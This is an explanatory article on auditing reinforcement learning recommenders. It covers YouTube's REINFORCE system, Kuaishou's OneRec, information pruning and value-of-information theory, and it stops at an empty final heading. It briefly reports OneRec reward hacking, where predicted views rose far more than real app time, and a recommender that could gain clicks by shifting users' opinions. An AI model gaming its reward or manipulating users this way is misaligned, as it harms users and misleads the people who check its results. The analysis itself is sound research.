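# Auditing why reinforcement learning recommenders act as they do

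## What a reinforcement learning recommender is

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as videos, shoes or news stories, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse, and shows them to a particular person. Many recommenders estimate how likely someone is to click on each item, or how long they will watch it, and show the items with the best estimates. A reinforcement learning recommender instead learns from the consequences of its own choices. It tries recommendations, records what people do, and adjusts its rule for choosing to increase a numerical score summed over a period of time. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021), the idea was already about two decades old but had been impractical for most of that time because older algorithms could not handle so many users and items. Deep neural networks made it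 practical at that scale.

### The vocabulary, with a video app

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning recommenders with an imaginary video app. When the user opens the app, a clip starts playing. She can swipe to skip it or watch to the end, and either way another clip follows. The recommender's only job is to pick that next clip.

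A *signal* is anything the app could record about a user: a skip, the seconds watched, the hour of the day, a press of "not interested". The signals that actually reach the recommender are its *observations*. The recommender uses them to build a *state*, the summary of past signals on which it bases its next choice. In the textbook version, the state contains everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. In real apps, the state is incomplete. If two people have identical viewing histories but one is bored and the other is tired, the app will assign both the same state.

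The *action* is the clip the app plays. The *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, such as seconds watched.

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses only the reward and the general form of the policy (a function from viewing history to next clip). An algorithm then finds the details by playing clips and measuring what happens. This includes playing some clips whose reward is still uncertain, which is called exploration. A designer could instead write the policy by hand. Gilbert and colleagues suggest playing recent clips on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end, but this policy would soon bore her and would never find topics she hasn't encountered yet.

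The quantity that training maximises looks like this:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. The index t counts clips from zero, r_t is the reward from clip t, and T is the number of clips in the session. The symbol 𝔼 means the expected value, an average over all the sessions that could occur under π. Sessions vary because users differ and the policy may choose partly at random. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards.

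*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) uses a γ of 0.9 for a music feed. Each track earns 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction she listened to. At this γ, a like ten tracks from now counts for about 0.35 of a like on the current track, and a like fifty tracks away for about 0.005. Discounting therefore sets a soft *horizon*, meaning how far into the future rewards count in training. Designers can also set a hard horizon by cutting the sum off, as the music feed does when the run of recommended tracks ends.

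Changing γ can change which clip the policy should play, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user would watch clip A for 60 seconds and then close the app. She would watch clip B for only 40 seconds, but would then stay for two more clips of 40 seconds each. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4 and A is worth 60, so the policy should play B. With γ at 0, only the current clip counts, so B is worth 40 and the policy should play A. The preferred clip changes when γ is about 0.37. The user and the clips are the same throughout, so an explanation that mentions only her tastes would leave out γ, which decided the choice.

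### Prediction, and prediction in a loop

A supervised ranker would handle the same two clips differently. It learns from past examples with known answers to predict an outcome such as watch time. A separate rule, usually written by engineers, then plays the clip with the highest prediction. Training penalises the gap between predicted and actual watch time on that clip alone, so what the user did next has no effect on the penalty. A perfect supervised ranker would therefore predict 60 seconds for A and 40 for B, and the app would play A. X uses a ranker of this type to predict how likely a user is to like or reply to each post.

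The boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning recommenders isn't sharp. Engineers can account for some of the future in a supervised model by training it to predict a slower outcome, such as whether the user comes back next week. Bandit algorithms learn from reward by trial and error but treat every choice as a fresh problem. Afsar and colleagues leave them out of their survey because a bandit's actions, by assumption, don't affect the state that follows. Gilbert and colleagues note that practitioners often count them as reinforcement learning anyway. A company that says it uses reinforcement learning may therefore mean a system that optimizes for little or nothing beyond the immediate reward.

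Gilbert and colleagues (2022) thought that deployed systems typically combine supervised models, which engineers update now and then, with hand-written policies that use the models' predictions. Each update uses data that the previous version's choices helped to produce. If this week's model favours cooking clips, next week's model is trained on plenty of data about cooking and very little about anything else. People also adapt to the recommender. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's face in a thumbnail, which at first predicts clicks very well. Once a recommender acts on that pattern, makers of poor videos start adding celebrity faces, and the pattern weakens. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction changes the population it is about.

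A retrained supervised model can thus shift what people watch and what creators make, although nothing in its training rewards such a shift. Auditors should therefore treat recommendations that drift over months, or that seem to pull a user along, as poor evidence that the platform uses reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues even call companies' strategic use of such models "human-driven RL". The metaphor is fair where staff release changes, watch the metrics and keep the changes that raised them.

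### The serving pipeline

Wherever the learning sits, it is usually one part of a longer process. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Platforms can't run a large model on every video for every request, so they narrow the catalogue in stages.

The first stage is *retrieval*, in which fast, fairly crude models, often several side by side, each propose items. A common design is the two-tower model, in which one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each item, and the system fetches the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. This is fast because the system can compute the items' numbers in advance. The proposals together form the *candidate pool*. The next stage is *ranking*, in which a slower and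 more detailed model scores everything in the pool. Kuaishou's older system had a pre-ranking step between retrieval and ranking. Further rules then filter out some items and spread out others for variety, which produces the *final list*.

Matveev and colleagues give a second reason, besides saving computation, for keeping retrieval and ranking separate. Rankers train on items that were already relevant, so their scores for irrelevant items can be badly wrong, and an earlier stage has to filter those items out.

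The order of the stages matters a good deal for explanation. If retrieval misses a clip, the ranker never scores it, so studying the ranker cannot explain why the user did not get it. The stages may also serve different goals. The OneRec team counts hundreds of goals at Kuaishou, from users, creators and the platform, and says that they affect the chain at different points.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

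*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic documented case of reinforcement learning in production, a YouTube model that handled just one stage of the recommendation process. The model was one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker scored its proposals before anything reached the homepage or the panel beside a video. The name comes from REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed it.

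The model's state is a vector that a recurrent neural network updates after each event, using the video and the page, device and time at which it was viewed. Videos shown on the page but not clicked earn zero reward, and the engineers left them out of the state update because they reasoned that users had probably not noticed them. Rewards count over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues justify the discount factor as a way to make the training estimates less noisy, so it shouldn't be read as Google's view of how much later viewing matters.

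The harder problem was the training data, which came from logs of older policies and YouTube's other recommenders. Chen and colleagues show the problem in a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward equals its number. The old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this imbalance ends up choosing each item with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. Their formula implies that the learner chooses the best item about 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst, and most often chooses the mediocre items 5 and 6, at 13.6% each.

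The remedy is importance weighting. Training multiplies each logged example by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose action a in state s, and β(a | s) is the probability that the old one did. Examples that the old policy rarely produced then count for more, and in the simulation the learner settles on item 10, as it should. In practice YouTube had no record of β for all its systems, so the team trained a second output of the network to estimate it from the logs. They kept only the ratio for the current action, dropping the ratios for later steps, and capped it at about 20, because a few enormous weights can swamp everything else. These shortcuts make training steadier at the price of some bias.

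In live tests, the correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the top-ranked videos but did not measurably change viewing time. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, though a count of views is weak evidence of that. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, increased viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against adding up such gains, since each improved system became the baseline for the next test. Other work from the period includes SlateQ, a method for choosing whole pages that Ie, Jain and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). Spotify later described a recommender for podcasts.

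### What current systems optimise

Some of the most detailed recent reports describe Kuaishou's OneRec, which merges retrieval and ranking into one network. The network produces recommendations roughly as a language model produces text. Every video has a code of three tokens, ordered from coarse to fine. The network generates a code, and the system looks up the matching video. In mid-2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps.

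In the first phase of training, the network only learns to imitate what the older pipeline had shown people. Reinforcement learning is then supposed to take it beyond imitation. For a random 1% of users in the training stream, the network generates 512 candidate videos and a separate reward model scores each one. Training raises the probability of candidates that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

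The main score, the P-Score, comes from a neural network that learned to combine clicks, long views, likes and other responses into one number per user and video. A format reward favours codes that correspond to real videos, which was needed because more than half of the codes did not after reinforcement learning. A third reward serves the platform's own aims. In the report's example, Kuaishou lowered the reward for videos from viral content farms once their share passed a set limit, and their exposure fell by 9.59%.

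This objective lacks the sum over time. The 512 candidates are alternative answers to a single request, and the formula includes neither later clips nor γ. Matveev and colleagues make the same criticism of OneRec and OxygenREC, another deployed system, saying that the training brings the recommender into agreement with a reward model but does not optimise long-term reward. In terms of the video app, OneRec has a horizon of one clip. Kuaishou reports a seven-day measure of user activity, but uses it to evaluate the finished system rather than to train it.

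Training a policy to agree with a reward model can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without delivering what the score was meant to represent. The OneRec team acknowledges a slight case in a test where the reward was the predicted chance that a user would view the video. Training on the model's own latest outputs, instead of those of its pre-trained version, raised that prediction by 5.61% but actual time in the app by only 0.04%.

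The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), published two months later, gives this risk as one reason for adding feedback from real users, with watch time adjusted so that long videos are not favored merely for their length. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on its Lite version compared with the first OneRec, though the new version also had a redesigned network. The OneRec family has since expanded to shopping with OneMall, which *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites.

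Research on longer horizons continues. Matveev and colleagues train their music retriever on the discounted return of whole sessions, and they estimate that it beats models that only predict the next track. They based this estimate on a public dataset and used a model to simulate listeners' responses, so it is weak evidence about what any platform's users get today. "Reinforcement learning" currently covers both YouTube's system, which sums rewards over hours, and Kuaishou's, which scores single videos, so an auditor has to find out which kind a platform runs.

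### The question an audit asks

In an audit, an auditor examines a system and backs each finding with evidence that other people can check. The auditor may work for the platform, a regulator or a university. An auditor of a reinforcement learning recommender asks why it showed a particular item to a particular person at a particular moment, and which of the available signals led to that choice.

Suppose the user of the video app skips three cooking clips in a row and the app plays a fourth. The state may not have included the skips, or the policy may have given them no weight. Retrieval may have returned almost nothing except cooking clips. Or the policy may have learned that people who skip three such clips tend to stay for an hour once they find one they like. The user sees the same result in every case, but the engineers would have to change a different part of the system for each cause.

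## Information pruning and where it happens

Two possible causes of that fourth cooking clip are that the skips were missing from the state and that everything except cooking was missing from the candidate pool. When such omissions are deliberate, Gilbert and colleagues call this *pruning information*. They define it as specifying a system's actions and states so that it can learn a policy more efficiently or reliably for a given task. The definition doesn't mention signals but still covers them, because a signal that engineers leave out can't contribute to the state.

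Their example is a self-driving car. It could watch the eyes of pedestrians at the kerb to predict who is about to cross, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone. Keeping a distance is a much cruder way to drive safely, but it is many orders of magnitude easier to train.

Pruning is one of four design choices in their typology, and they pair each with a characteristic risk.

| Design choice | What the designer decides | Risk |
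|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow: information passes between roles that shouldn't share it |
| Defining rewards | Which number training maximises | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which states and actions the system works with | Regulatory capture: public bodies reshape a field to suit the system's inputs |
| Training multiple agents | Which other learning systems share the environment | Goodhart's law: a measure stops working once others respond to it strategically |

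Designers may prune information because computing power or data flow is limited, or because they want to test how well a system works with very simple signals. With fewer inputs, the policy may also learn faster or more reliably. Twenty yes-or-no signals, for example, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a recommender that treated each combination separately would meet most of them rarely or never. Neural networks reduce this problem by treating similar states alike, but they still have to learn the effect of each extra input from noisy data.

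Gilbert and colleagues object to pruning only when designers do it without documenting it. Tesla, for example, decided to run its Autopilot software on cameras alone, while its competitor Waymo also used radar and laser sensors. Tesla claimed that the simpler design was more reliable, but it didn't document how the change affected the cars' following distance, for instance, so outsiders couldn't judge the tradeoff. Gilbert and colleagues propose keeping a written record of such choices, which they call a Reward Report.

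### What pruning is not

A recommender works under *partial observability* when its observations leave out something that matters for what happens next. The video app has no way to measure boredom, so no engineer pruned it. But the app could pass a press of "not interested" to the policy, so if it doesn't, somebody chose to leave it out or let that happen. The policy behaves the same way in both cases, so an auditor can't tell them apart by studying the policy and has to find out what the app was able to collect.

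Researchers also use "pruning" to mean deleting inactive users from the datasets on which they compare algorithms. Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, tested this on five datasets, dropping users with fewer than 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 recorded interactions. In some datasets, as few as 2% of users remained. Traditional algorithms scored better when Winter both trained and tested them on the pruned data, but most of the advantage disappeared in tests on the full data. Information pruning instead removes inputs or options from a recommender, which may still serve every user. Dataset pruning still matters when reading the research, because almost every version of MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, contains only users with at least 20 ratings, so readers can learn little about newcomers from results on it.

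Data minimisation, a privacy principle in EU data protection law, requires organisations to collect and keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. A platform can prune a press of "not interested" from the state and still store it for years, which does nothing for the user's privacy. If the platform deletes the press to protect privacy, the policy can no longer use it, and an auditor can no longer check whether it would have mattered.

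### Following a press of "not interested"

Suppose the user of the video app presses "not interested" on a cooking clip and gets another one the next day. The press could have lost its effect in six places.

The button press may never have entered the logs, because engineers may have built the button only to hide the clip on her phone, without sending a record to the company's servers. Or the company may have logged the press and deleted it when its retention period ended. An auditor could learn from the app's code or the retention rules that such presses go unrecorded or are later deleted, but couldn't recover this one.

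Even if the log records the press, engineers still choose which logged events become the model's inputs, known as features. In Gilbert and colleagues' imaginary app, the policy uses only the videos the user has watched or skipped, so the press would be left out at this step, as unclicked videos were in YouTube's REINFORCE model.

Sometimes engineers write a rule that discards data. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) built PGPR, a research system, from Amazon purchases and reviews. In the beauty category, the average user had links to about 807 review words but only 9 purchases, so the researchers kept only words that occurred fewer than 5,000 times and passed a test of distinctiveness. Auditors can trace feature choices well because the raw events stay in the log, and the feature list or filtering rule shows why they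 were excluded.

Truncation discards the oldest events first. If the state covers the last 100 events, the press will drop out after 100 more, which may take less than an hour on a short-video app. Someone chose the limit of 100 without deciding to drop this particular press. An auditor who has the log and knows the limit can work out exactly when the press dropped out of the state.

Shortening a recommender's memory doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Xian and colleagues varied how many previous steps PGPR could use when choosing the next one. They measured accuracy with NDCG, a score, here in percent, that rises when products the person bought appear near the top of the list. On beauty products, it rose from 3.24 with no history to 5.45 with one step, then fell to 5.34 with two. They suspect that the extra step was redundant or even misleading, but the drop is small and they report no margin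 of error.

A press that hasn't been removed by this point reaches the encoder, the network that condenses the features into the list of numbers used as the state. Training may leave the encoder with weights that give the press almost no influence on the state. What the encoder keeps depends on what helps to earn reward, not on a designer's restriction, so this isn't strictly pruning in the 2022 sense. If the platform stores the model's inputs, the press is still among them, and anyone with access to the model can run it with and without the press and compare the results.

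The reward formula is a separate issue that belongs under "defining rewards" in the typology. When the reward is watch time, a press lowers the reward only if the user also watches less. If the press is in the state but not in the reward, it can still help the policy predict what she will watch. If it is in the reward but not in the state, the policy learns to avoid clips that tend to annoy people like her, but can't respond to her pressing the button yesterday. An auditor who can read the formula will see immediately whether it has a term for the press.

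The press can also reach the ranker and change nothing. Suppose the ranker marks cooking clips down heavily after a press, but retrieval works from an older summary of her tastes and proposes almost only cooking clips. The ranker then plays whichever cooking clip it marks down least. The ranker received the press, but retrieval had already discarded the alternatives to cooking. The final list doesn't show this. To detect it, an auditor needs a saved copy of the candidate pool or a way to rebuild it, which the platform has to arrange in advance.

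### Pruning steps in a knowledge graph

Retrieval prunes actions rather than signals. This pruning is easier to inspect in two academic systems because their designers published the exact rule for which actions to keep. Both systems ran on recorded or simulated data, not on a live platform.

PGPR treats recommendation as a walk through a knowledge graph. Its nodes are users, products, brands, categories and review words, and its links are relations such as "bought" or "made by". A policy trained with REINFORCE starts at the user and takes up to three steps. If the walk ends on a product, PGPR can recommend that product and present the route as the explanation. One route led from a user to a shampoo the user had bought, then to the word "nourish" from its reviews, then to a conditioner with the same word in a review.

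Every possible step is an action, and some nodes offer thousands. In the CD category the average product has links to almost 3,000 review words. Before the policy chooses, a scoring function therefore ranks the steps for the user in question and keeps only the top n, normally 250:

$$\tilde{A}_t(u) = \{(\ell, e) \in A_t : \text{rank of } f(u,e) \le n\}$$

Here A_t is the set of steps open at time t, and the step (ℓ, e) follows link ℓ to node e. The score is

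$$f(u,e) = \langle \mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\ell}_1 + \dots + \boldsymbol{\ell}_k,\; \mathbf{e} \rangle + b_e$$

The bold letters are lists of numbers, learned beforehand, that represent the user, the types of link and the node. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two lists point in the same direction. To score a brand, for example, the function adds the numbers for "bought" and "made by" to the user's numbers, then measures how well the sum matches the brand's numbers. The last term, b_e, raises or lowers a node's score by the same amount for every user.

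The policy gives each removed step a probability of zero. Training is also unlikely to correct a mistaken removal, because for products the pruning score is the same function that Xian and colleagues use to compute the reward. If the learned numbers give a conditioner too low a score for some user, pruning may cut the step that leads to it, and the reward would have been low even if the policy had reached it.

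Xian and colleagues tried values of n from 100 to 500, in increments of 50, on beauty products and clothing. The recommendations matched held-out purchases slightly better when pruning kept fewer steps. This could mean the scoring function removes mostly useless steps. But every version had the same amount of training, and larger sets of actions take more exploration, so the versions with larger sets may have needed more training. Xian and colleagues raise this possibility, and their test can't rule it out.

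PGPR makes another cut when it produces recommendations, following only the steps the trained policy rates most probable. The number of options it keeps at each step matters a good deal, even when the total number of routes is the same. With 120 routes per user, keeping 10 options at the first step, 12 at the second and 1 at the third gave an NDCG of 5.93 on beauty products, while keeping 20, 3 and 2 gave 4.60. The route from shampoo to conditioner shows the user the steps PGPR took but nothing about either cut.

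### A threshold that moves

PGPR applies one limit to everybody. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, argue that the right number of options changes within a session. A few items may be enough when someone's preferences are clear, and more are useful when several alternatives remain plausible. Their method, RLCP (Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Pruning), relies on a critic, a network that estimates how much reward would eventually follow from each item. RLCP keeps every item whose estimate lies within a margin τ of the best one, up to a fixed cap. After each request it adjusts the margin:

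$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

The term e_t is 1 after a miss, when no sufficiently good item fell within the margin, and 0 after a hit. The designers choose α, the miss rate they will tolerate, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.1 and η at 1, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Si and Wei prove that the observed miss rate approaches α even while the critic and the policy keep changing, provided the scores stay within a bounded range. This guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could still fall mostly on one kind of user.

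Their more useful result for auditors splits the reward a policy loses into two parts. Write Q\*(s, a) for the expected total reward from showing item a in state s and choosing perfectly ever after. *Filtering loss*, Δ(s), is the gap between the best item available and the best item that survived pruning. *Selection loss*, ζ(s), is the gap between the best survivor and the policy's average choice. For a session with no fixed end,

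$$J^{*} - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\Delta(s) + \zeta(s)\big]$$

where J\* is the best achievable score and the average runs over the states that the policy actually visits, with earlier ones weighing more.

Suppose the best clip would lead to 1,000 seconds of discounted viewing, the best surviving clip to 990, and the policy's average choice to 970. The filtering loss is 10 seconds and the selection loss is 20. If γ is 0.9 and the gaps are the same in every state, the policy ends up 300 seconds short. Pruning accounts for 100 of those seconds, and a better ranker could recover only the other 200.

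Pruning can also make no difference. RLCP never removes the item its critic scores highest, so a system that always showed that item would make the same choice with or without pruning. Pruning matters when chance, the make-up of the whole page or the user's choice determines which of the remaining items is selected. Retrieval is riskier because its cruder models can remove the item that the ranker would have put first. Si and Wei point out that later pruning can't bring such items back, so the misses accumulate. If retrieval loses every good item in 10% of requests, and the next pruning step does the same in 10% of the remainder, 19% of requests have no good items left.

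Si and Wei tested two versions of RLCP against four reinforcement learning methods that always keep a fixed number of items. They ran the tests in KuaiSim, a program that simulates how users respond and when they leave, with data from either KuaiRand-Pure, a dataset drawn from Kuaishou's logs, or MovieLens 1M. In all 19 combinations of dataset, reward, list size and user patience, one of the RLCP versions showed the largest number of distinct items, 1.11 to 5.21 times as many as the best of the other four methods. Sessions were about equally long, partly because many methods reached the simulator's limit on session length.

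In 17 of the 19 combinations, however, the best competitor earned more total reward than both RLCP versions. The shortfall was under 3% on KuaiRand-Pure but between 7% and 20% on MovieLens 1M, and the results don't show how much of it came from filtering and how much from selection. The moving threshold probably doesn't explain the wider exposure, because it removed few items beyond those the cap had already removed. The largest reduction was from 6 items to an average of 4.47, and most were far smaller.

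The experiment also leaves dislikes out of the reward. KuaiSim's simulated users disliked videos at rates of 0.50 to 0.57 on KuaiRand-Pure, but the reward counted only clicks in some runs and only likes in others. The same users liked videos at rates of 0.55 to 0.63, so their behavior isn't very realistic.

Registering a miss in RLCP requires knowing whether any good item survived pruning, including items that nobody has seen. The simulator can provide this information because it has a response probability for every item, though only for the immediate response, not the rest of the session. A real platform records responses only to the items it showed, so Si and Wei accept that it would need a model of the missing responses or some other check. KuaiRand-Pure suggests one such check, because Kuaishou had inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds. People's responses to those videos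 are direct evidence about items that Kuaishou's pipeline would often have left out.

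## Which signals a reward-maximising policy ignores

Whether an encoder keeps a press of "not interested" depends on whether the press helps the policy earn reward. Theorists have worked out exactly when a signal helps an ideal policy, one that earns as much reward as its inputs allow. This depends on the reward, the horizon and the other signals in the state, so what users want for themselves matters only where it affects the reward.

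### What a report of regret is worth

Suppose the video app can start a session with clip A, which people watch for 10 minutes, or clip B, which they watch for 8. In an earlier survey, half of the app's users reported regret after clips like A. After A, those users return for a second session with a probability of 0.5. Everyone else returns after A, and all users return after B. Anyone who returns watches for another 10 minutes.

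With a horizon of one session, A yields 10 minutes and B yields 8 for every viewer. The policy should play A to everyone, so the survey answers can't improve its choice.

Now suppose the horizon covers both sessions, without discounting. If the policy doesn't receive the answers as input, playing A to everyone yields 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 minutes per user, because a quarter of all users don't return. Playing B to everyone yields 8 + 10 = 18, so B is better. A policy that receives the answers can play B to the regretful users, for 18 minutes each, and A to the others, for 20. The average is 19, so the answers add 1 minute per user.

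The value of the answers also depends on how heavily training discounts the second session. If γ is 0.4 or less, A is best for everybody, so the answers have no value. As γ increases from 0.4 to 0.8, their value rises to 1 minute, and it stays there for higher γ.

If regret instead never affects whether people return, A yields 20 minutes over two sessions and B yields 18 for all users, regretful or not. The answers are then worth nothing to the policy at any horizon, however much the regret matters to users. If engineers changed the reward to subtract 3 minutes for every regretted clip, the answers would be worth half a minute per user even with a one-session horizon.

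Some deployed recommenders have had training horizons short enough to make certain signals useless. A survey answer that only predicted whether people came back the next day would be useless for YouTube's REINFORCE model or OneRec, because neither counts rewards that far ahead in training.

### When two histories can share a state

One way to make the idea exact is to ask which histories a recommender can treat as the same, which researchers call *state abstraction*. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups earlier proposals under five rules for what two histories must have in common before they can share a state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.) Each rule in the table allows at least as much merging as the one above it. The right-hand column concerns Q-learning, a standard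 algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience.

| Two histories may share a state if they agree on | Does Q-learning then find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| The reward from every action and the chances of each next state | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever policy follows | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the best policy follows | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes, though its estimates may never settle unless the policy collecting the data stays fixed |
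| The best action only | Not always |

A small change to the regret example shows how the last two rules differ. Suppose regretful users return with probability 0.9 after A, instead of 0.5. A then yields 19 minutes from them and 20 from everyone else, while B yields 18 from both groups. The last rule merges the groups because A is the best clip for both, but the rule above it keeps them apart because A's value differs between them.

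Merging two states only because they share the same best action can make Q-learning choose the wrong action one step earlier. Say clip C brings 6 minutes of viewing and leaves the user content, while clip D brings 8 and leaves her regretful. The same clip is the best one to play next in either mood, but she will watch it for 20 minutes if content and 10 if regretful. C therefore leads to 26 minutes in total and D to 18. If the two moods share a state, Q-learning gives that state a single value, v, and compares 6 + v with 8 + v. It chooses D and loses 8 minutes. The policy doesn't need the user's mood to pick the next clip, but the learning algorithm needs it to value the previous one correctly.

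Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, show the same failure in a small grid world where each state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both positions and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its value requires both positions, and preserving only the best action requires just the horizontal position. Standard planning methods that use only the horizontal position produce a worse policy in new versions of the grid. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each state, may still work when states are merged this way. REINFORCE is a policy search method, so whether merging states does damage can depend on the training algorithm as well as on the signal.

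The rules based on optimal values are also hard to use, because finding the best action and its value usually means solving the original problem first. Nobody has done that for a platform with millions of videos. In practice, engineers merge histories that merely look similar. But abstraction discards information and may leave an agent unable to represent policies that earn high reward, as Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*.

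A state that is good enough for choosing clips may still be too coarse for an audit. In the version where regretful users return with probability 0.9, the policy can safely ignore the survey answers. But an auditor may want to estimate from the logs what would have happened if regretful users had seen B, and to do that she has to know which users were regretful. The five rules concern learning a policy, so *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for evaluating one.

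### The value of information

A different approach is to take a single signal and work out how much reward the policy would lose without it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes represent the decision and the reward. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the policy has access to that variable before it acts.

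To find out whether a signal has value of information, add an arrow from the signal to the decision if there isn't one already. Then compare the most reward any policy could earn with the arrow and without it. For one decision, the difference is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid o}\big[\max_a Q(o,x,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{x \mid o}\big[Q(o,x,a)\big]\Big]$$

Here o is the other observations, x is the value of the signal, and Q(o, x, a) is the expected reward from action a. The first term is the expected reward when the policy chooses after seeing x, and the second is the expected reward when it chooses before seeing x. In the regret example, they are 19 and 18.

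The difference in this formula is zero exactly when, given any set of other observations, the same action is best whatever the signal's value. So for a single decision, a signal has no value of information exactly when the policy could merge histories on the best action. Clips C and D show why this equivalence isn't enough to protect a learner that makes a series of decisions.

Everitt and colleagues also provide a test that needs only the diagram, without any numbers. A signal X is worthless if

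$$X \perp U^{D} \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^{D} \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where D is the decision, U^D is the reward that the decision can affect, and Pa^D is everything the policy observes. In words, anyone who already knew the other observations and the action would learn nothing more about that reward from X. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other test based on the diagram alone can identify more worthless signals.

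The diagram alone can prove that a signal is worthless, but not that it is valuable. If regret never affects returning, there is no arrow from one to the other, and that is enough to prove the survey answers worthless. If regret does affect returning, the arrow is there whether regretful users return with a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, yet the survey answers are worth a minute in one case and nothing in the other.

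The definition covers only things that the decision can't influence, because the consequences of a choice aren't available to the policy when it makes that choice. It therefore includes a survey answer about last week's clips but excludes the regret that tonight's clip will cause.

Whether a signal adds anything also depends on the other observations. Suppose that regretful users, and nobody else, close the app within a minute of finishing a clip like A, and that the state records this. The survey answer and the early exit then give the same information about regret, so removing one has no effect unless the other is removed too, in which case the full minute is lost. An auditor who tests signals one at a time could wrongly conclude that the app has no use for information about regret.

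Everitt and colleagues describe a related case in which a hypothetical university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. A model given only the school can still respond to race. Similarly, deleting the survey answers doesn't stop a policy from responding to regret if early exits remain in the state.

A policy can also benefit from changing something it doesn't observe. In another of their examples, a recommender's posts shift a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks. The recommender could get more clicks by changing her opinions, even if it never receives a signal about them.

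### Are a short-term recommender's features enough?

Since nobody can compute these criteria for a real platform, engineers need a shortcut. The easiest is to train a long-term policy on the features of an existing short-term recommender. Hallak, Mansour and Yom-Tov (2017) did a version of this in *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems*. They built the state from numbers that a standard method had learned for predicting whether a user would accept a recommendation, and assumed that these numbers held most of the relevant information about the user.

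One of the paper's own examples shows why the assumption might fail. A user may be quite likely to accept a weight-loss or dating app, but may also feel insulted by the suggestion and avoid the recommender from then on. Numbers chosen to predict acceptance may not be much help in predicting who will take offence.

Ie and colleagues are more explicit in the paper that introduced SlateQ. They say a good state should predict the user's immediate response, and should predict the next state about as well as her full history would. These two conditions are sound, and close to the strictest of the five rules. Ie and colleagues then say that the features of existing short-term recommenders typically meet both, and that engineers can often verify the second by inspecting the features and considering what they mean.

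The survey answers in the regret example fail the second condition. Without them, the app predicts that every user has a 75% chance of returning after A. With them, it predicts 50% for regretful users and 100% for everyone else. But the answers don't improve predictions of immediate watch time, so a team building a short-term recommender would have had no reason to include them. Inspecting the feature list probably wouldn't help, because a missing feature is hard to notice that way.

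Ie and colleagues offer a three-week live test on YouTube as evidence for the claim. They replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the production model's inputs and network structure. Users who received these recommendations had more engagement time per session than the control group, and the gain was statistically significant.

This shows that the existing features were good enough to beat a short-term policy, but not that they were sufficient. In the regret example, a short-term policy plays A to everyone and earns 17.5 minutes over two sessions. A long-term policy without the survey answers plays B and earns 18, so a live test would correctly report an improvement of half a minute. But a long-term policy with the answers could earn 19, a further gain twice as large. Ie and colleagues didn't test sufficiency, which would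 have required comparing their model with a long-term model that had additional signals.

The claim could be roughly true for YouTube, since a large production system may well contain indirect traces of regret. It is a sensible starting point for engineers, but an auditor shouldn't accept it as proof that a long-term recommender already has every signal it could use.

### CIDS: keeping what recommendations change

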